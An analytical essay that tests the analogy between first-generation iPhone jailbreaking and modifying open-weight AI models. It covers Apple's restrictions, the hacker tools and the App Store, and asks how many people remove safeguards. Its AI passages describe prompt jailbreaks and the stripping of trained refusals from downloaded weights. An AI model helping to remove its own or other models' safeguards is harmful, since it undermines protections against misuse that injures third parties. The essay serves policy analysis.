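# Does iPhone jailbreaking before the App Store predict how people will modify AI models?

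## Locked phones, downloadable models and the argument that links them

Jailbreaking a phone means removing its built-in restrictions so that it can run software the maker has not approved. The practice became widely known with Apple's first iPhone, which went on sale on 29 June 2007 and had no way for owners to add programs. Until Apple opened its App Store in July 2008, anyone who wanted other software on the phone had to jailbreak it.

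Developers of artificial intelligence models now face a seemingly similar situation. Several companies publish models that anyone can download and run. These models are trained to decline certain requests, and some users remove that tendency. People also use the word "jailbreaking" for getting round an AI model's restrictions. The shared word suggests an argument that because owners broke the iPhone's locks and little harm came of it, users will treat AI models the same way with much the same result. That argument depends on what the two cases have in common, starting with what each restriction was and where it was located.

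### What the first iPhone allowed

Eighteen days before the iPhone's launch, Apple's press release *iPhone to Support Third-Party Web 2.0 Applications* (2007) invited outside developers to write web applications for the phone. These could place a call, send an email or show a location in Google Maps. Steve Jobs, then chief executive, said this approach would keep the phone secure and reliable. The applications had to run inside Safari, the phone's web browser, and could not be standalone programs, according to AppleInsider's *iPhone to support third-party Web 2.0 applications*. RCR Wireless' *iPhone to accept third-party apps* (2007) pointed out that Apple did not supply a software development kit, the set of tools for writing programs that run directly on a device, although other handset makers widely did.

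Programmers objected that the phone was plainly a computer. *The App Store*, a chapter of O'Reilly's handbook *iPhone: The Missing Manual*, says Apple replied that it wanted to protect the stability of the phone and of AT&T's network. It also needed time to build a sandbox, a walled-off part of the operating system where outside programs could run without disturbing the phone's main functions. By this account, the restriction was partly a temporary measure while Apple prepared to allow outside programs.

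Jailbreaking is easy to confuse with unlocking and sideloading. Unlocking makes a phone work with a carrier other than the one that sold it, so an owner with no interest in new software could still have reason to unlock an iPhone. *Cell Blocks for Cell Hacks*, a 2009 article in Reason magazine, makes the same distinction between unlocking, which concerns networks, and jailbreaking, which concerns software. Sideloading means installing software from outside the maker's approved channel. Some devices permit it through an ordinary setting, so the owner doesn't have to remove any restrictions. The 2007 iPhone had no such setting, so an owner had to jailbreak it first.

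Apple could respond to a jailbreak with a firmware update, new system software that might fix the flaw the jailbreak relied on. The handbook warned that an update could also leave a jailbroken phone inoperable. Section 1201 of US copyright law bans bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, with exemptions that the Copyright Office reviews every three years. The Office granted one for phone jailbreaking in 2010. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, says the exemption covers other operating systems as well as apps from sources the owner chooses (EFF, 2018).

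### What a downloaded model contains

A model of the kind behind ChatGPT consists largely of numbers called weights. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) explains that the weights determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it, for instance by training it further on one songwriter's lyrics until it writes in that style. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek have all released such models, many of which can write working code or generate lifelike images, according to the public radio station WYSU (2026).

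Open weights give downloaders less than open-source software does, because developers commonly withhold the training data. Nobel and colleagues compare the downloader to someone who has a cake but cannot work out the ingredients. Without the data, the downloader cannot rebuild the model but can still adjust it enough to remove a refusal.

Four kinds of restriction can keep a user from using all of a model's capabilities, and their effectiveness differs greatly once the weights are on the user's own computer.

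A trained refusal is a model's learned tendency to decline certain requests. Safety training teaches the model to recognise categories of harmful request from a finite set of examples, which cannot cover every possible request. TDWI's *What Is Jailbreaking?*, an explainer for businesses, therefore treats refusal as a probability and warns against relying on it as a secure perimeter. The tendency is stored in the weights, so it comes with the download and keeps working as before until somebody changes it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) holds that a user with enough data and effort can undo any model's safeguards, and that protective techniques can at best make this laborious. People often call a model modified in this way "uncensored".

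An external filter is separate software that screens a model's inputs or outputs. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, and Casper and colleagues see real value in doing so. But the person running the model chooses whether to use the filter and can trivially disable it.

The licence terms that come with a downloadable model are promises about how it will be used, and they have no effect on what the software does. Meta's licence for its Llama 3.2 model listed forbidden purposes and excluded any company with more than 700 million monthly users. Nobel and colleagues judge that removing the safeguards from a Llama model plausibly breaches Meta's licence.

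The last kind is access only through the vendor's servers. People who use ChatGPT send their requests to OpenAI's computers and never hold the weights. Customers can customise the model only through a connection that OpenAI controls, and OpenAI can block certain training material. This lets the vendor watch for misuse, check who its customers are, cut some of them off, or correct a faulty model for everyone at once. A developer loses these controls over downloaded copies and has no reliable way to recall them.

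When someone downloads a model, the trained refusal is therefore the only restriction that already works. The licence relies on courts to enforce it, and the filter, if there is one, works only if the user agrees to run it. The iPhone's restrictions were also on a device the customer held, but Apple kept supplying the phone's system software after the sale.

### How "jailbreak" passed from phones to chatbots

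The word "jailbreaking" may have begun on Unix systems, where an administrator could confine a program to a "jail" of selected files. iPhone owners gave it its modern sense, and within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 people were applying it to chatbots. On 5 March 2023 the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted a passage on his blog about OpenAI's efforts to stop users tricking ChatGPT into behaving badly, a practice "known as jailbreaking". The passage explains the term, which suggests that many readers still needed a definition.

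A month later Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts*, called the term a homage to the ways people got round restrictions on devices like iPhones to add their own apps. Metz profiled Alex Albert, a computer science student who collected jailbreak prompts on a website and likened a successful one to reaching the next level of a game. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society placed people like Albert in a line of tinkerers that began with the telephone hackers of the 1950s. Technical surveys gave the same derivation. *Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models* (2024) explains the term's use for phones before applying it to AI, and *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026) also starts from Apple's devices.

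Some people disliked borrowing the word "jailbreaking" from phones. *Stop calling it jailbreaking ChatGPT*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that a clever prompt releases nothing, because it leaves the weights unchanged and only steers the model towards another of the many ways of responding it learned from its training text. One commenter still thought the phone sense fit perfectly. Another thought it was a category error to call a chatbot "jailbroken" when nothing inside it had changed.

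The objection is right about prompts. A prompt jailbreak is a request worded so that an unmodified model answers what it would normally refuse. The effect ends with the conversation, and the next user gets the same refusals. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor can also act against the user. OpenAI told Metz that it would warn or suspend people who kept trying, and might ban them. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, expected updates to block some prompts and users to find new ones. Changing the weights alters the model itself, so the altered copy answers anyone who runs it, without special wording, for as long as somebody keeps it.

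US computer-misuse law may not treat clever prompting and changing a model's weights very differently. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that calling clever prompting "hacking" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is a stretch, and that it is still a stretch when a user changes the weights, because the provider has already handed over the entire model.

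Someone who alters a model's weights does roughly what the iPhone owner did, changing something in their own possession. Prompt jailbreaking is closer to the contest that followed between owners and Apple. Fortune's *No one ever went to jail for jailbreaking* (2010) describes three years of cat and mouse between hackers and the company, and TDWI applies the same image to chatbots. With a downloaded model, the vendor can publish a better version but can do nothing about the copy already on someone's disk. An argument that combines the contest over chatbots with the ownership of downloaded models therefore draws a parallel with the iPhone that neither case supports alone.

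### The argument from precedent

Writers who bring up the iPhone in connection with AI mostly stop at the word. Spelled out, the argument behind it has four premises:

1. People want what a restriction withholds.
2. A few skilled people remove the restriction and package the result for others.
3. The vendor cannot stop this, but can shrink it by opening an approved channel.
4. Downloadable models share the features that produced this outcome.

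The conclusion is that people will treat downloadable models much as they treated the iPhone.

iPhone owners almost certainly wanted more software on their phones, but demand for a model without refusals is less certain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that many users will lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards from open-weight models. A lack of skill matters little if someone else removes the safeguards and shares the modified model, but if users lack the incentive, the argument would fail at premise 1.

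This kind of sharing has also happened with many devices besides phones. Mandel, Choksi and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* that what ordinary owners could change on their devices depended mainly on which tools experts had built for them, and less on their own ability. One volunteer project that replaces the software on internet routers now supports nearly 2,300 devices, and somebody had to examine the original software once for each of them. The same may be happening with AI models. WYSU reported in May 2026 that removing a model's guardrails used to take time and deep expertise but had recently become much more accessible and popular. AI models also have redistributors, who repackage other people's modified models to run on ordinary computers.

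Premise 3 makes two claims, that vendors cannot stop removal and that an approved channel reduces it, and the first could be true even if the second is false. "Cannot stop" is too strong if it suggests that vendors are helpless, since Mandel and colleagues note that manufacturers' updates repeatedly broke the community's tools for robot vacuum cleaners and smart-home devices. An approved channel is the vendor's own route to what its restrictions withhold. Apple's was the App Store, and the nearest thing in AI is a vetted-access programme, in which a developer opens restricted abilities to users it has checked. Apple could open its store to every owner because it had no lasting objection to outside programs, but a developer that trains a model to refuse help with building a weapon does not plan to offer that help to the public later.

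The argument depends mainly on premise 4, and how strong that premise must be depends on the prediction. People draw three predictions from the precedent. The first is that some users will remove refusals from models, which requires only that users hold the weights, that some of them want the refusals gone, and that a few know how to remove them. The second is about how common removal will be, which depends on how many people want it, how easy the packaged result is to use, and how good the approved alternative is.

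The remaining prediction, that removal will be harmless, rests on the intuition that people may do what they like with their own property. Fortune gave the example of an owner who has paid full price for an iPhone and may hit it with a hammer or drop it in a blender, and wrote that the struggle with Apple had "always seemed just that: a game". The intuition is persuasive when a mistake harms only the owner, as with a phone that stops working, but less so when the modified thing can help its owner injure somebody else. For AI models, the relevant measure is marginal risk, the harm a technology adds beyond what people could already do without it. This risk need not rise and fall with the number of users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has low expectations of the ordinary user but is concerned about highly motivated malicious actors, and a small number of them might be enough to cause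 that added harm.

### When a precedent supports a prediction

An analogy supports a prediction only if the two cases share the features that caused the outcome. Sharing the name "jailbreaking" is not enough, and the difference between a physical phone and a model file matters only if it affects those causes. For example, if few owners jailbroke their phones after 2008 because the App Store gave most of them what they wanted, that low rate would not help predict how many people will modify a model whose developer offers no equivalent.

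Nobel and colleagues apply much the same test to the comparison between open-weight models and Linux, the open-source operating system, accepting it only where the same mechanism is at work. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had used the comparison to defend open-weight models and had argued that openness makes models safer. Open-source software does benefit from having many people inspect it, because those who find a fault can often trace its cause in the source code and repair it. Outsiders can find faults in an open-weight model too, but without the training data they often cannot trace the cause, so part of the mechanism that made Linux reliable is missing.

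Policymakers reason from precedent all the time, often successfully, as *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) concedes while arguing that AI strains inherited frameworks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defends historical cases as evidence but warns that no two are ever entirely parallel. Matthijs Maas wrote the fullest study of this kind of reasoning, the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, which collects 55 analogies for AI, from the brain to nuclear weapons. Maas does not want to abolish analogies, and holds that one cannot strictly be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. Maas also warns that an analogy may miss a key trait of the new technology, and one of the examples is close to the iPhone case. In debates over publishing risky AI research, some people have reasoned from computer security, where disclosing a flaw has traditionally helped defenders patch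 it. But the social weaknesses that AI might exploit could be far harder to patch, or impossible. Phone jailbreaking resembles the computer security case in that the vendor could issue patches.

A comparison can be useful even if it fails as a forecast. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, and found that several uses of the analogy do not require the two fields to be closely alike. Researchers used the nuclear case to describe rivalry between states, to warn about schemes that had failed, and to justify discussing bold proposals. Sometimes they learned from the differences between the fields. For example, the difficulty of inspecting software showed why a copy of the International Atomic Energy Agency would struggle with AI. The iPhone comparison could similarly help researchers identify which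 conditions kept jailbreaking contained and check whether open-weight models meet them.

Hatz also relays two cautions from scholars who work with historical cases, that history offers no direct counterfactuals and that a single precedent is a sample of one. Both apply to the iPhone. Nobody can rerun 2007 with an App Store in place on the first day and count how many owners still jailbreak their phones. The routers and vacuum cleaners that Mandel and colleagues describe enlarge the sample for premise 2, because they show the same division between experts and ordinary owners. They add little to the case for harmlessness, because a reprogrammed vacuum cleaner poses little danger to anyone but its owner.

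## How iPhone owners ran unapproved software before July 2008

Apple sold its millionth iPhone 74 days after launch, according to a company press release (Apple, 2007). By then outsiders had learned to run their own programs on the phone, and owners with no technical training could install those programs from a catalogue. Events in the year before the App Store opened are the main evidence for two parts of the argument from precedent: that a few skilled people remove restrictions for everyone else, and that a vendor can win users back by offering an approved channel.

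### What the first lock consisted of

Later iPhones check each program for a digital signature, a code showing that Apple approved the program and nobody has altered it since. Many accounts of 2007 assume the first iPhone did the same.

Three weeks after the iPhone's launch, the security consultants Miller, Honoroff and Mason (2007) listed what kept outside programs off the phone in *Security Evaluation of Apple's iPhone*. A computer connected by cable could reach only a small part of the phone's file system, which did not include the programs. Apple had released no development kit, and nobody outside Apple had a compiler, the tool that turns code into a working program, for the phone's combination of processor and operating system.

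The iPhone had few defenses beyond these obstacles. Every important process ran with full administrative rights, so anyone who took over one of them controlled the whole phone. Miller and colleagues built a web page that made an unmodified iPhone send them its owner's text messages, contacts and call history. They thought the closed file system did little to stop remote attackers and existed to protect AT&T's exclusive hold on the phone.

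Their list of obstacles does not include a signature check on programs. In Threatpost's *Five Years Later, the iPhone's Legacy is Secure* (2012), Charlie Miller said the original phone had no mandatory code signing. He misremembered another detail in that interview, saying he had no jailbreak to work with, although the 2007 paper describes using one to retrieve crash reports. But *How the DevTeam conquered the iPhone* (Sanglard, 2024), which reconstructs the year from archived copies of the hackers' website, supports him on signing. The first iPhone verified Apple's own system software at each stage of startup, but it did not check a program's signature before running it.

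Sources disagree about when Apple added that check. Sanglard thinks it probably came in the September 2007 update. MacRumors' *iPhone 1.1.1 Harder to Hack* (2007) quotes Andrew Welch of the software company Ambrosia, who said on the day of that update that Apple seemed to be locking the phone down with "encryption and signing". Jay Freeman, a programmer who spent the following winter preparing software for jailbroken phones, gave a later date. His *Bypassing iPhone Code Signatures* (2008) describes the requirement as something Apple had just introduced in test versions of the phone's software, and connects it with the App Store. Welch was guessing within hours of the release, whereas Freeman had worked on the autumn and winter versions and would have run into the check if they had included it. The check most likely came with the 2008 software, and the phone that people jailbroke in the summer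 of 2007 certainly lacked it.

Even specialists often date the App Store-era restrictions to the iPhone's launch. The security firm Technologeeks described code signing as mandatory "as of day one" in its conference slides, then corrected the date in a footnote to around the time the App Store opened. Threatpost wrote that first-generation owners installed programs only from the App Store, which did not exist for the phone's first year.

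The speed of the first jailbreak is poor evidence of how quickly people get past a lock designed to keep programs out. Once somebody builds and shares a missing compiler, nobody has to build it again, but a signature check applies to every new program, and Apple could strengthen it with each software version.

### From "Hello World" to a catalogue

The first people to get past these obstacles mostly wanted to change carriers. A group called the iPhone Dev Team formed to make the phone work on any network and reported its progress on a public website, sometimes hour by hour. Sanglard followed the updates from Canada, where Apple did not yet sell the phone. The website tracked six goals, including running outside programs, and the last was unlocking the phone for use on other networks.

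By about 8 July the team could write to the phone's entire file system. Until then, iTunes, Apple's program for loading music and photos, could place files only inside one folder, the "jail" that the team was breaking out of. Owners first used the new access for small changes such as custom ringtones, according to The Next Web.

The compiler took longer. At least twelve people worked on the tools for building programs, though the team credited much of the work to a member known as Nightwatch, who did it in near isolation. Nightwatch then produced the first outside program, which only displayed the words "Hello World". Engadget dates the program to 19 July and Cult of Mac's *Today in Apple history* to 20 July. The earlier date fits better with the paper by Miller and colleagues, who wrote on 19 July that the group had learned to build programs "in the last couple of days".

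Installing anything still meant following a long set of instructions until late summer, when the software company NullRiver released Installer. The owner connected the phone to a Mac and ran a companion program that put Installer on the phone, then picked other programs from a list on the phone itself. In *Hack your iPhone*, Cutts (2007) was amazed at how quickly this had happened, since a week earlier there had been only multi-step guides and now nobody had to type a command.

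Ordinary owners were using Installer by early September 2007. One reader, who commented on Cutts's post on 5 September, the day Apple cut the phone's price to $399, had used Installer the night before. MacStories' *Before the App Store* gives a later date, placing Installer after the first public jailbreak with clear instructions, in October 2007.

By September the work was divided among several groups. The Dev Team and other hackers found flaws in the phone and wrote tools to exploit them. NullRiver made those tools usable by a general audience. Other people ran repositories, online lists of programs that Installer could read. Anyone could set one up and announce its address, as Freeman's *Packaging Issues with AppTapp* (2008) explains. Developers wrote the programs, which a separate packager might then prepare for the repositories.

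Many owners at the end of this chain used the software without understanding how any of it worked. One of Cutts's readers had installed a number of programs and asked the other readers what the programs were for. Several readers installed so many that they pushed Installer off the bottom of the home screen, which could show only 16 icons. They then couldn't open Installer to remove the other programs. Another reader's phone stopped working after a jailbreak crashed halfway through, so the reader took it back to the shop, made up a story and got a new phone.

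### What the programs added

The first iPhone had about a dozen built-in programs, none of them games, and it could not copy and paste text, record video or send picture messages. Jailbreakers added some of these missing features within months and others over several years.

A few early programs made up for shortcomings in the phone's design. SummerBoard added wallpaper and let the home screen scroll, which solved the problem of the missing icons. Voice Notes recorded sound, Navizon located the phone, and Apollo and Mobile Chat added instant messaging to a phone that came with only text messages and email. Cutts enjoyed having a terminal, a window for typing commands directly to the operating system, and "walking around with UNIX in your pocket".

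Other programs took advantage of the touch screen. Lights Off was a puzzle game in which the player tapped a grid of lights to turn them all off. It came second in a contest for iPhone programs at C4, a conference for independent developers. The winner was a video-conferencing program, although the iPhone had no front camera at the time. According to MacStories, Craig Hockenberry, a developer at the software company Iconfactory, thought Lights Off was the better sign of what was to come because it improved a physical toy by putting it on a screen. iMore's *App Store Year Zero* also names Tap Tap Revolution, a rhythm game, and Twitterrific, which displayed messages from Twitter.

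In 2007 Apple objected to any outside code running on the phone, whatever the code did. It did not regard anything these programs did as dangerous in itself, and it later allowed many games, voice recorders and messaging programs into its own store. A trained refusal in an AI model, by contrast, depends on what the user asks for.

### Apple's September update

Apple said little in public about outside programs that summer, and its first open dispute with the hackers was about unlocking. Several companies had already been taking orders for unlocks at up to $99 each when the Dev Team published a free one on 12 September. Gulf News' *Apple's software update paralyses hacked iPhones* reported that unlocking appealed particularly to Europeans who had bought phones in the United States, because Apple would not sell the iPhone in Europe until November.

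Steve Jobs took questions from reporters in London on 18 September 2007, at the announcement of the iPhone's British launch. He described a "constant cat-and-mouse game" in which people would try to break in and Apple's job was to stop them, according to AppleInsider's *Steve Jobs fields questions following Apple's UK iPhone launch*. PCR's *Steve Jobs says Apple will aspire to stay ahead of hackers* (2007) adds the remark "I’m not sure if we are the cat or the mouse." Jobs was answering a question about carriers, but writers often quote these lines as Apple's view of jailbreaking.

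Six days later Apple warned that unlocking programs had damaged the software on some phones, and that the next update would probably leave those phones permanently inoperable. It also said that any modification voided the warranty, according to CIO's *iPhone unlock hackers promise to fight Apple updates* (2007). In an Associated Press interview that Gruber (2007) quoted on the blog Daring Fireball, Phil Schiller, Apple's head of marketing, denied that Apple was deliberately disabling phones.

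The update, version 1.1.1, came out on 27 September and removed every outside program. Owners could not simply reinstall Installer, because it worked only with the three earlier versions of the phone's software. MacRumors' *3rd Party Apps Disabled in iPhone 1.1.1* (2007) advised readers who cared about such programs to wait before updating. Owners who had added programs but had not unlocked the phone mostly lost only the programs. MacRumors' *Apple Releases iPhone 1.1.1 Update* (2007) reports that one such phone, owned by the site, returned to Apple's software, reactivated itself and kept working.

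Unlocked phones fared worse, though not consistently. Fortune's *How Apple “Bricked” the iPhone* (2007) collected reports of some that stopped working and others that ran normally but only on AT&T's network. The update also broke some phones with added programs and a few unmodified ones. Over the following weekend, somebody found a way to return a phone to the previous software version, so TidBITS's *iPhone 1.1.1 Adds Features and Updates Security* called the disabled phones only "mostly dead".

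Owners could keep their unofficial programs by not installing the update, but they would then miss its music store, louder speakerphone and security fixes. Apple could not delete a program from a phone against its owner's wishes, but it made modified phones gradually less attractive than updated ones by continuing to add improvements that owners wanted.

### The web jailbreak and the October letter

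The hackers needed about two weeks to jailbreak version 1.1.1. MacStories dates the Dev Team's public jailbreak to 10 October. Another jailbreak that autumn only required the owner to visit a web page on the phone. It used a flaw in how the phone handled one type of image file. A hostile website could have used the same flaw to take over the phone, so the jailbreak fixed the flaw afterwards.

On 17 October 2007, Apple published a letter in which Jobs wrote, "We want native third party applications on the iPhone," and said developers would get a software development kit in February. He attributed the delay to security, because Apple wanted to give developers an open platform while protecting owners from viruses and privacy attacks, aims he called "diametrically opposed". He praised Nokia for refusing to run programs on some new phones unless they had a digital signature traceable to a known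 developer. This foreshadowed the signing requirement that came with the App Store.

In *Steve Jobs: Apple Will Open iPhone to 3rd Party Apps*, Elmer-DeWitt (2007) reprinted Jobs's letter announcing the change in Fortune and called it a reversal. Four months earlier, Jobs had told developers that web applications were enough, and three weeks earlier, an iPhone update had erased the first generation of unapproved programs.

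Apple kept blocking unapproved software after it promised a kit. Early in November, British reviewers found that the iPhones about to go on sale in Britain came with version 1.1.2, which closed the image flaw. *Apple Set to Disable iPhone Apps* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2007) said that one-click installation had by then made unofficial programs "almost mainstream", citing the 144,000 downloads in three days that the developers of one such tool reported. Some bloggers again told readers to put off updating. Unlike the September version, the November one came already installed on new phones, so British buyers could not avoid it by declining an update.

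The fix worked only for a while. Cutts's readers later reported using Installer on version 1.1.2 and then on 1.1.4. Meanwhile, Apple made deeper changes. From version 1.1.3, in early 2008, programs ran with an ordinary user's rights instead of full control of the phone, as Miller and colleagues had recommended the previous July. This also broke some of the jailbreakers' tools, which their developers had to repair. The same change could therefore improve security for everyone and make unofficial software harder to maintain.

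### Cydia, and the opening of the App Store

Installer suited simple programs, but it could not automatically fetch other packages that a program needed. Freeman wanted to bring the programming language Java to the phone, which meant dividing the software into many packages that relied on one another. Every day Freeman heard from users whose software did not work, always because they had not installed a required package. Freeman had reported another fault to the makers of Installer in late November and was still waiting for a reply months later.

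Freeman responded with Cydia, a new catalogue built on a system that Debian, a version of Linux, had long used to install and update software. It was named after *Cydia pomonella*, the moth whose larva is the worm found in apples. In *Bringing Debian APT to the iPhone* (2008), Freeman argued that the phone was a small computer and should have working versions of the standard Unix tools, many of which were faulty in the existing package. Freeman had already adapted well over a hundred pieces of software. Cydia's code was public, while NullRiver had promised to publish Installer's code but had not.

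Cydia came out on 28 February 2008, about a week before Apple presented its developer kit. Digital Trends' *Meet the man running the jailbreaking market*, based on an interview with Freeman, gives that date. iClarified's *Cydia Packager Looks To Replace Installer.app* (2008) appeared that evening, and Gruber (2008) recommended Cydia the next day, which rules out the March release date given by The Next Web.

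Owners used Installer to put Cydia on the phone, so Cydia did not replace it at once, and Freeman kept both. Freeman told Digital Trends that the first iPhone had seemed to lack everything an ordinary Nokia phone had, until friends showed what a jailbroken one could do.

Apple presented its software development kit in March 2008. Developers would pay $99 a year, Apple would approve each program, and users could install programs only from the App Store, with a narrow exception for small-scale distribution. Within days the Dev Team published a picture of what it said was a jailbroken test version of the new iPhone software, according to MacRumors' *iPhone 2.0 Firmware Jailbroken Already* (2008). The App Store opened on 10 July with 500 programs, a figure from an Apple court filing (2021).

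Some developers found Apple's official route harder than jailbreaking. Two weeks after the App Store opened, Szablewski (2008) complained in *iPhone Code Signing Sucks* that getting a program onto a phone had been free and easier with a jailbreak. Szablewski had just gone through Apple's whole signing procedure to test a program on a real device.

Others found the exchange worthwhile, including the Iconfactory, which moved Twitterrific from the unofficial catalogue to the App Store. Hockenberry told iMore that Apple's 30 per cent share of sales had seemed a little high at first. But Apple would handle downloads and payments, and customers would trust a program Apple had approved not to damage their phones. Programs from the unofficial catalogue came without that assurance, as Cutts's readers had discovered.

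The internet radio company Pandora also used jailbroken iPhones, but only to develop its app before the App Store opened. Its chief technology officer, Tom Conrad, asked Scott Forstall, who ran iPhone software at Apple, how to prepare for the store. Forstall replied that "it wouldn't be a waste of your time to jailbreak some iPhones", and suggested building a version with the unofficial tools while Apple finished its own. MacRumors' *Scott Forstall Encouraged Pandora to Jailbreak iPhones to Get a Head Start* (2021) reports that Pandora's engineers did so. Pandora's app was the first radio app in the App Store, and nine months later it was on 21 per cent of iPhones.

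### Did jailbreaking force Apple to open the phone?

The timing suggests, but does not prove, that jailbreakers forced Apple to allow third-party apps. Jobs's letter came a week after the Dev Team's public release, and MacStories suggests that the release may have provoked it. Neowin's *How Apple is inspired by the jailbreak community* goes further and credits jailbreakers with the idea of the App Store itself. Installer preceded the App Store by almost a year.

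Testimony also shows that Apple changed its mind about allowing native programs from outsiders. In a deposition for Epic Games's lawsuit against Apple, Forstall named Jobs as the most prominent of the executives who opposed allowing any. Jobs's October letter did not mention this opposition. Forstall was the strongest advocate for allowing them, and he described heated arguments with Jobs in the testimony, published in 9to5Mac's *Scott Forstall deposition in Epic vs Apple case focuses on early days*.

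But documents from the same lawsuit show that Jobs changed course before the October jailbreak. 9to5Mac reports that in an email about an August 2007 executive meeting, Jobs proposed discussing whether to open the iPhone to developers and named EA Games as a likely early partner. On 2 October, Bertrand Serlet, the head of software engineering, sent Jobs and Forstall a short plan for a developer kit. Serlet urged them to "do it right this time" and not rush out something half-finished, according to Slashdot. *More Documents From Epic vs. Apple* (2021) reports that Jobs replied within 45 minutes: "Sure, as long as we can roll it all out" at the Macworld conference on 15 January.

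Jobs had therefore agreed to the kit eight days before the release that supposedly provoked the letter, so Cult of Mac's statement that he held out until early 2008 is also wrong.

Jailbreaking may still have influenced Apple's decision to allow native programs. The August discussion came after "Hello World", and Serlet's email came five days after an update that had angered developers by deleting their work. By then jailbreakers had shown that outsiders could write good programs for the phone and that owners would take some trouble to get them. Someone at Apple very likely noticed. However, none of the documents records what persuaded Jobs, and Apple had other reasons to reconsider. Developers had received the web applications coldly in June, before anyone outside the company had a phone to jailbreak, and Forstall had argued for native programs, saying web ones would never be as good.

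iMore's explanation for the delay is that Apple was short of staff more than of will, because the people who would have to build the kit had only just finished a forced march to ship the phone. The dates fit this fairly well. Jobs asked for January, the letter promised February, the kit arrived in March and the store in July. Apple does not seem to have had a finished plan in a drawer, as it might have if the restriction had always been temporary. Jailbreaking probably strengthened Forstall's side of the argument and may have brought the decision forward by some months. The evidence does not show that Apple would otherwise have kept the phone closed.

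The iPhone case gives premise 3 only limited support, because in 2007 the jailbreakers were pressuring a company whose head of iPhone software, Forstall, already agreed with them. He testified that he hadn't minded people building "something cool" for the phone without permission, and he promised to be endlessly vigilant only against people who used a jailbreak to create malicious code.

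## How many people modify, and who does the work

The second prediction that people draw from the iPhone is that many users will modify AI models, just as many owners jailbroke their phones. Testing it requires knowing what share of owners jailbroke their phones and what share of users modify AI models. The phone figures that writers usually quote either measure unlocking or come from the years after the App Store opened. For AI, researchers have counted the modified models on the main public website, but nobody has counted the people who use them.

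### Phones that buyers meant to unlock

On a call with analysts in October 2007, Tim Cook, then Apple's chief operating officer, said his "current guess" was that people had bought 250,000 of the 1.4 million iPhones sold so far, about 18 per cent, intending to unlock them. This is the best-known figure from the iPhone's first year, but Cook did not say how Apple had arrived at it. Fortune's report on the call, *Apple*, suggested that Apple might have subtracted the phones activated on AT&T's network from the phones sold. That method would miss phones that owners activated with AT&T and unlocked later.

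Cook's figure is a poor measure of jailbreaking. Owners had to get an unlocking program onto the phone before they could run it, so most people who unlocked their phones had probably jailbroken them too. But the figure leaves out AT&T customers who jailbroke only to add a game or a messaging program, and it includes buyers who meant to unlock a phone and never did. The iPhone Dev Team put downloads of its free unlocking program at half a million, twice Cook's figure. If each download unlocked a different phone, that would be more than a third of all the iPhones sold.

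Apple had sold 3.75 million iPhones by the end of 2007, but AT&T had activated just under 2 million and European carriers had sold about 350,000. In *The case of the 1.4 million missing iPhones*, Elmer-DeWitt (2008) reported two analysts' attempts to account for the rest. Toni Sacconaghi of Sanford Bernstein assumed that people had bought 20 per cent of the phones, or 750,000, to unlock them, and concluded that about 670,000 were sitting unsold. Gene Munster of Piper Jaffray assumed that shops and warehouses held a normal five weeks' stock, about 512,000 phones, and concluded that people had bought 838,000 to unlock. Each analyst assumed the figure that the other was estimating, and neither had counted any unlocked phones, let alone jailbroken ones.

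The other numbers from that year are download counts that toolmakers reported. There is no reliable count of jailbroken phones before July 2008. This is a serious gap for the argument from precedent, because that was the only year in which iPhone owners had no approved way to install programs, so it most resembles the situation of someone whose AI model refuses a request and whose vendor offers no other way to get an answer.

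### Where "one in ten" comes from

The common claim that owners jailbroke about one iPhone in ten dates from 2009 and later. Much of the evidence comes from Jay Freeman, whose catalogue, Cydia, was by then the first program a jailbreak installed. In a 2009 comment to the Copyright Office supporting an exemption for jailbreaking, Freeman reported that 1.6 million devices worldwide had Cydia, at least a quarter of them in the United States. About 300,000 devices contacted Cydia each day and more than 650,000 each week.

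Freeman got the total by counting device identifiers, numbers unique to each iPhone or iPod Touch, over the previous month. He warned that download counts and counts of internet addresses both "drastically overestimate" how many users a program has. He avoided those measures even though he had a motive to report a higher number, since he was trying to persuade the Copyright Office that jailbreaking mattered to a great many people. The total still depends heavily on the period, and the monthly figure is more than five times the daily one. The comment doesn't give a total for all Apple devices, so the figure can't be converted to a percentage.

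The Next Web's *Cydia and Jailbreak apps* (2011) reports that Cydia had 4 million users in August 2009, around 10 per cent of all iPhone and iPod Touch owners. The article does not explain where this number came from or why it is so much higher than Freeman's. Cydia may have grown very quickly that year, or the 4 million may include everyone who had ever installed it.

Freeman later asked Flurry, an app analytics company, what share of the Apple devices in use had Cydia, and Flurry said between 6 and 12 per cent. Speaking in London in September 2011, Freeman said the share dropped to 6 per cent whenever Apple released new firmware, because people updated to get the new features. It then gradually rose back to 12 per cent before the next release. The "one in ten" figure falls within this range, but The Next Web cautioned that nobody could confirm it.

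By April 2011 Cydia had 4.5 million weekly users, about seven times the weekly figure in Freeman's comment. The share of devices that were jailbroken apparently stayed in a similar range, which suggests jailbreaking grew about as fast as Apple's sales.

These percentages all describe owners who already had the App Store. The rate in 2007 could have been higher, because jailbreaking was the only way to add a program, or lower, because jailbreaking was difficult for the first few months. The "one in ten" rate is therefore from the wrong period to apply to AI models, and it halved and doubled again within a single release cycle.

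### Three counts of modified models

Most of what researchers know about modified models comes from Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing open-weight models. Anyone with an account can upload a model there, and the site hosts both original and modified models.

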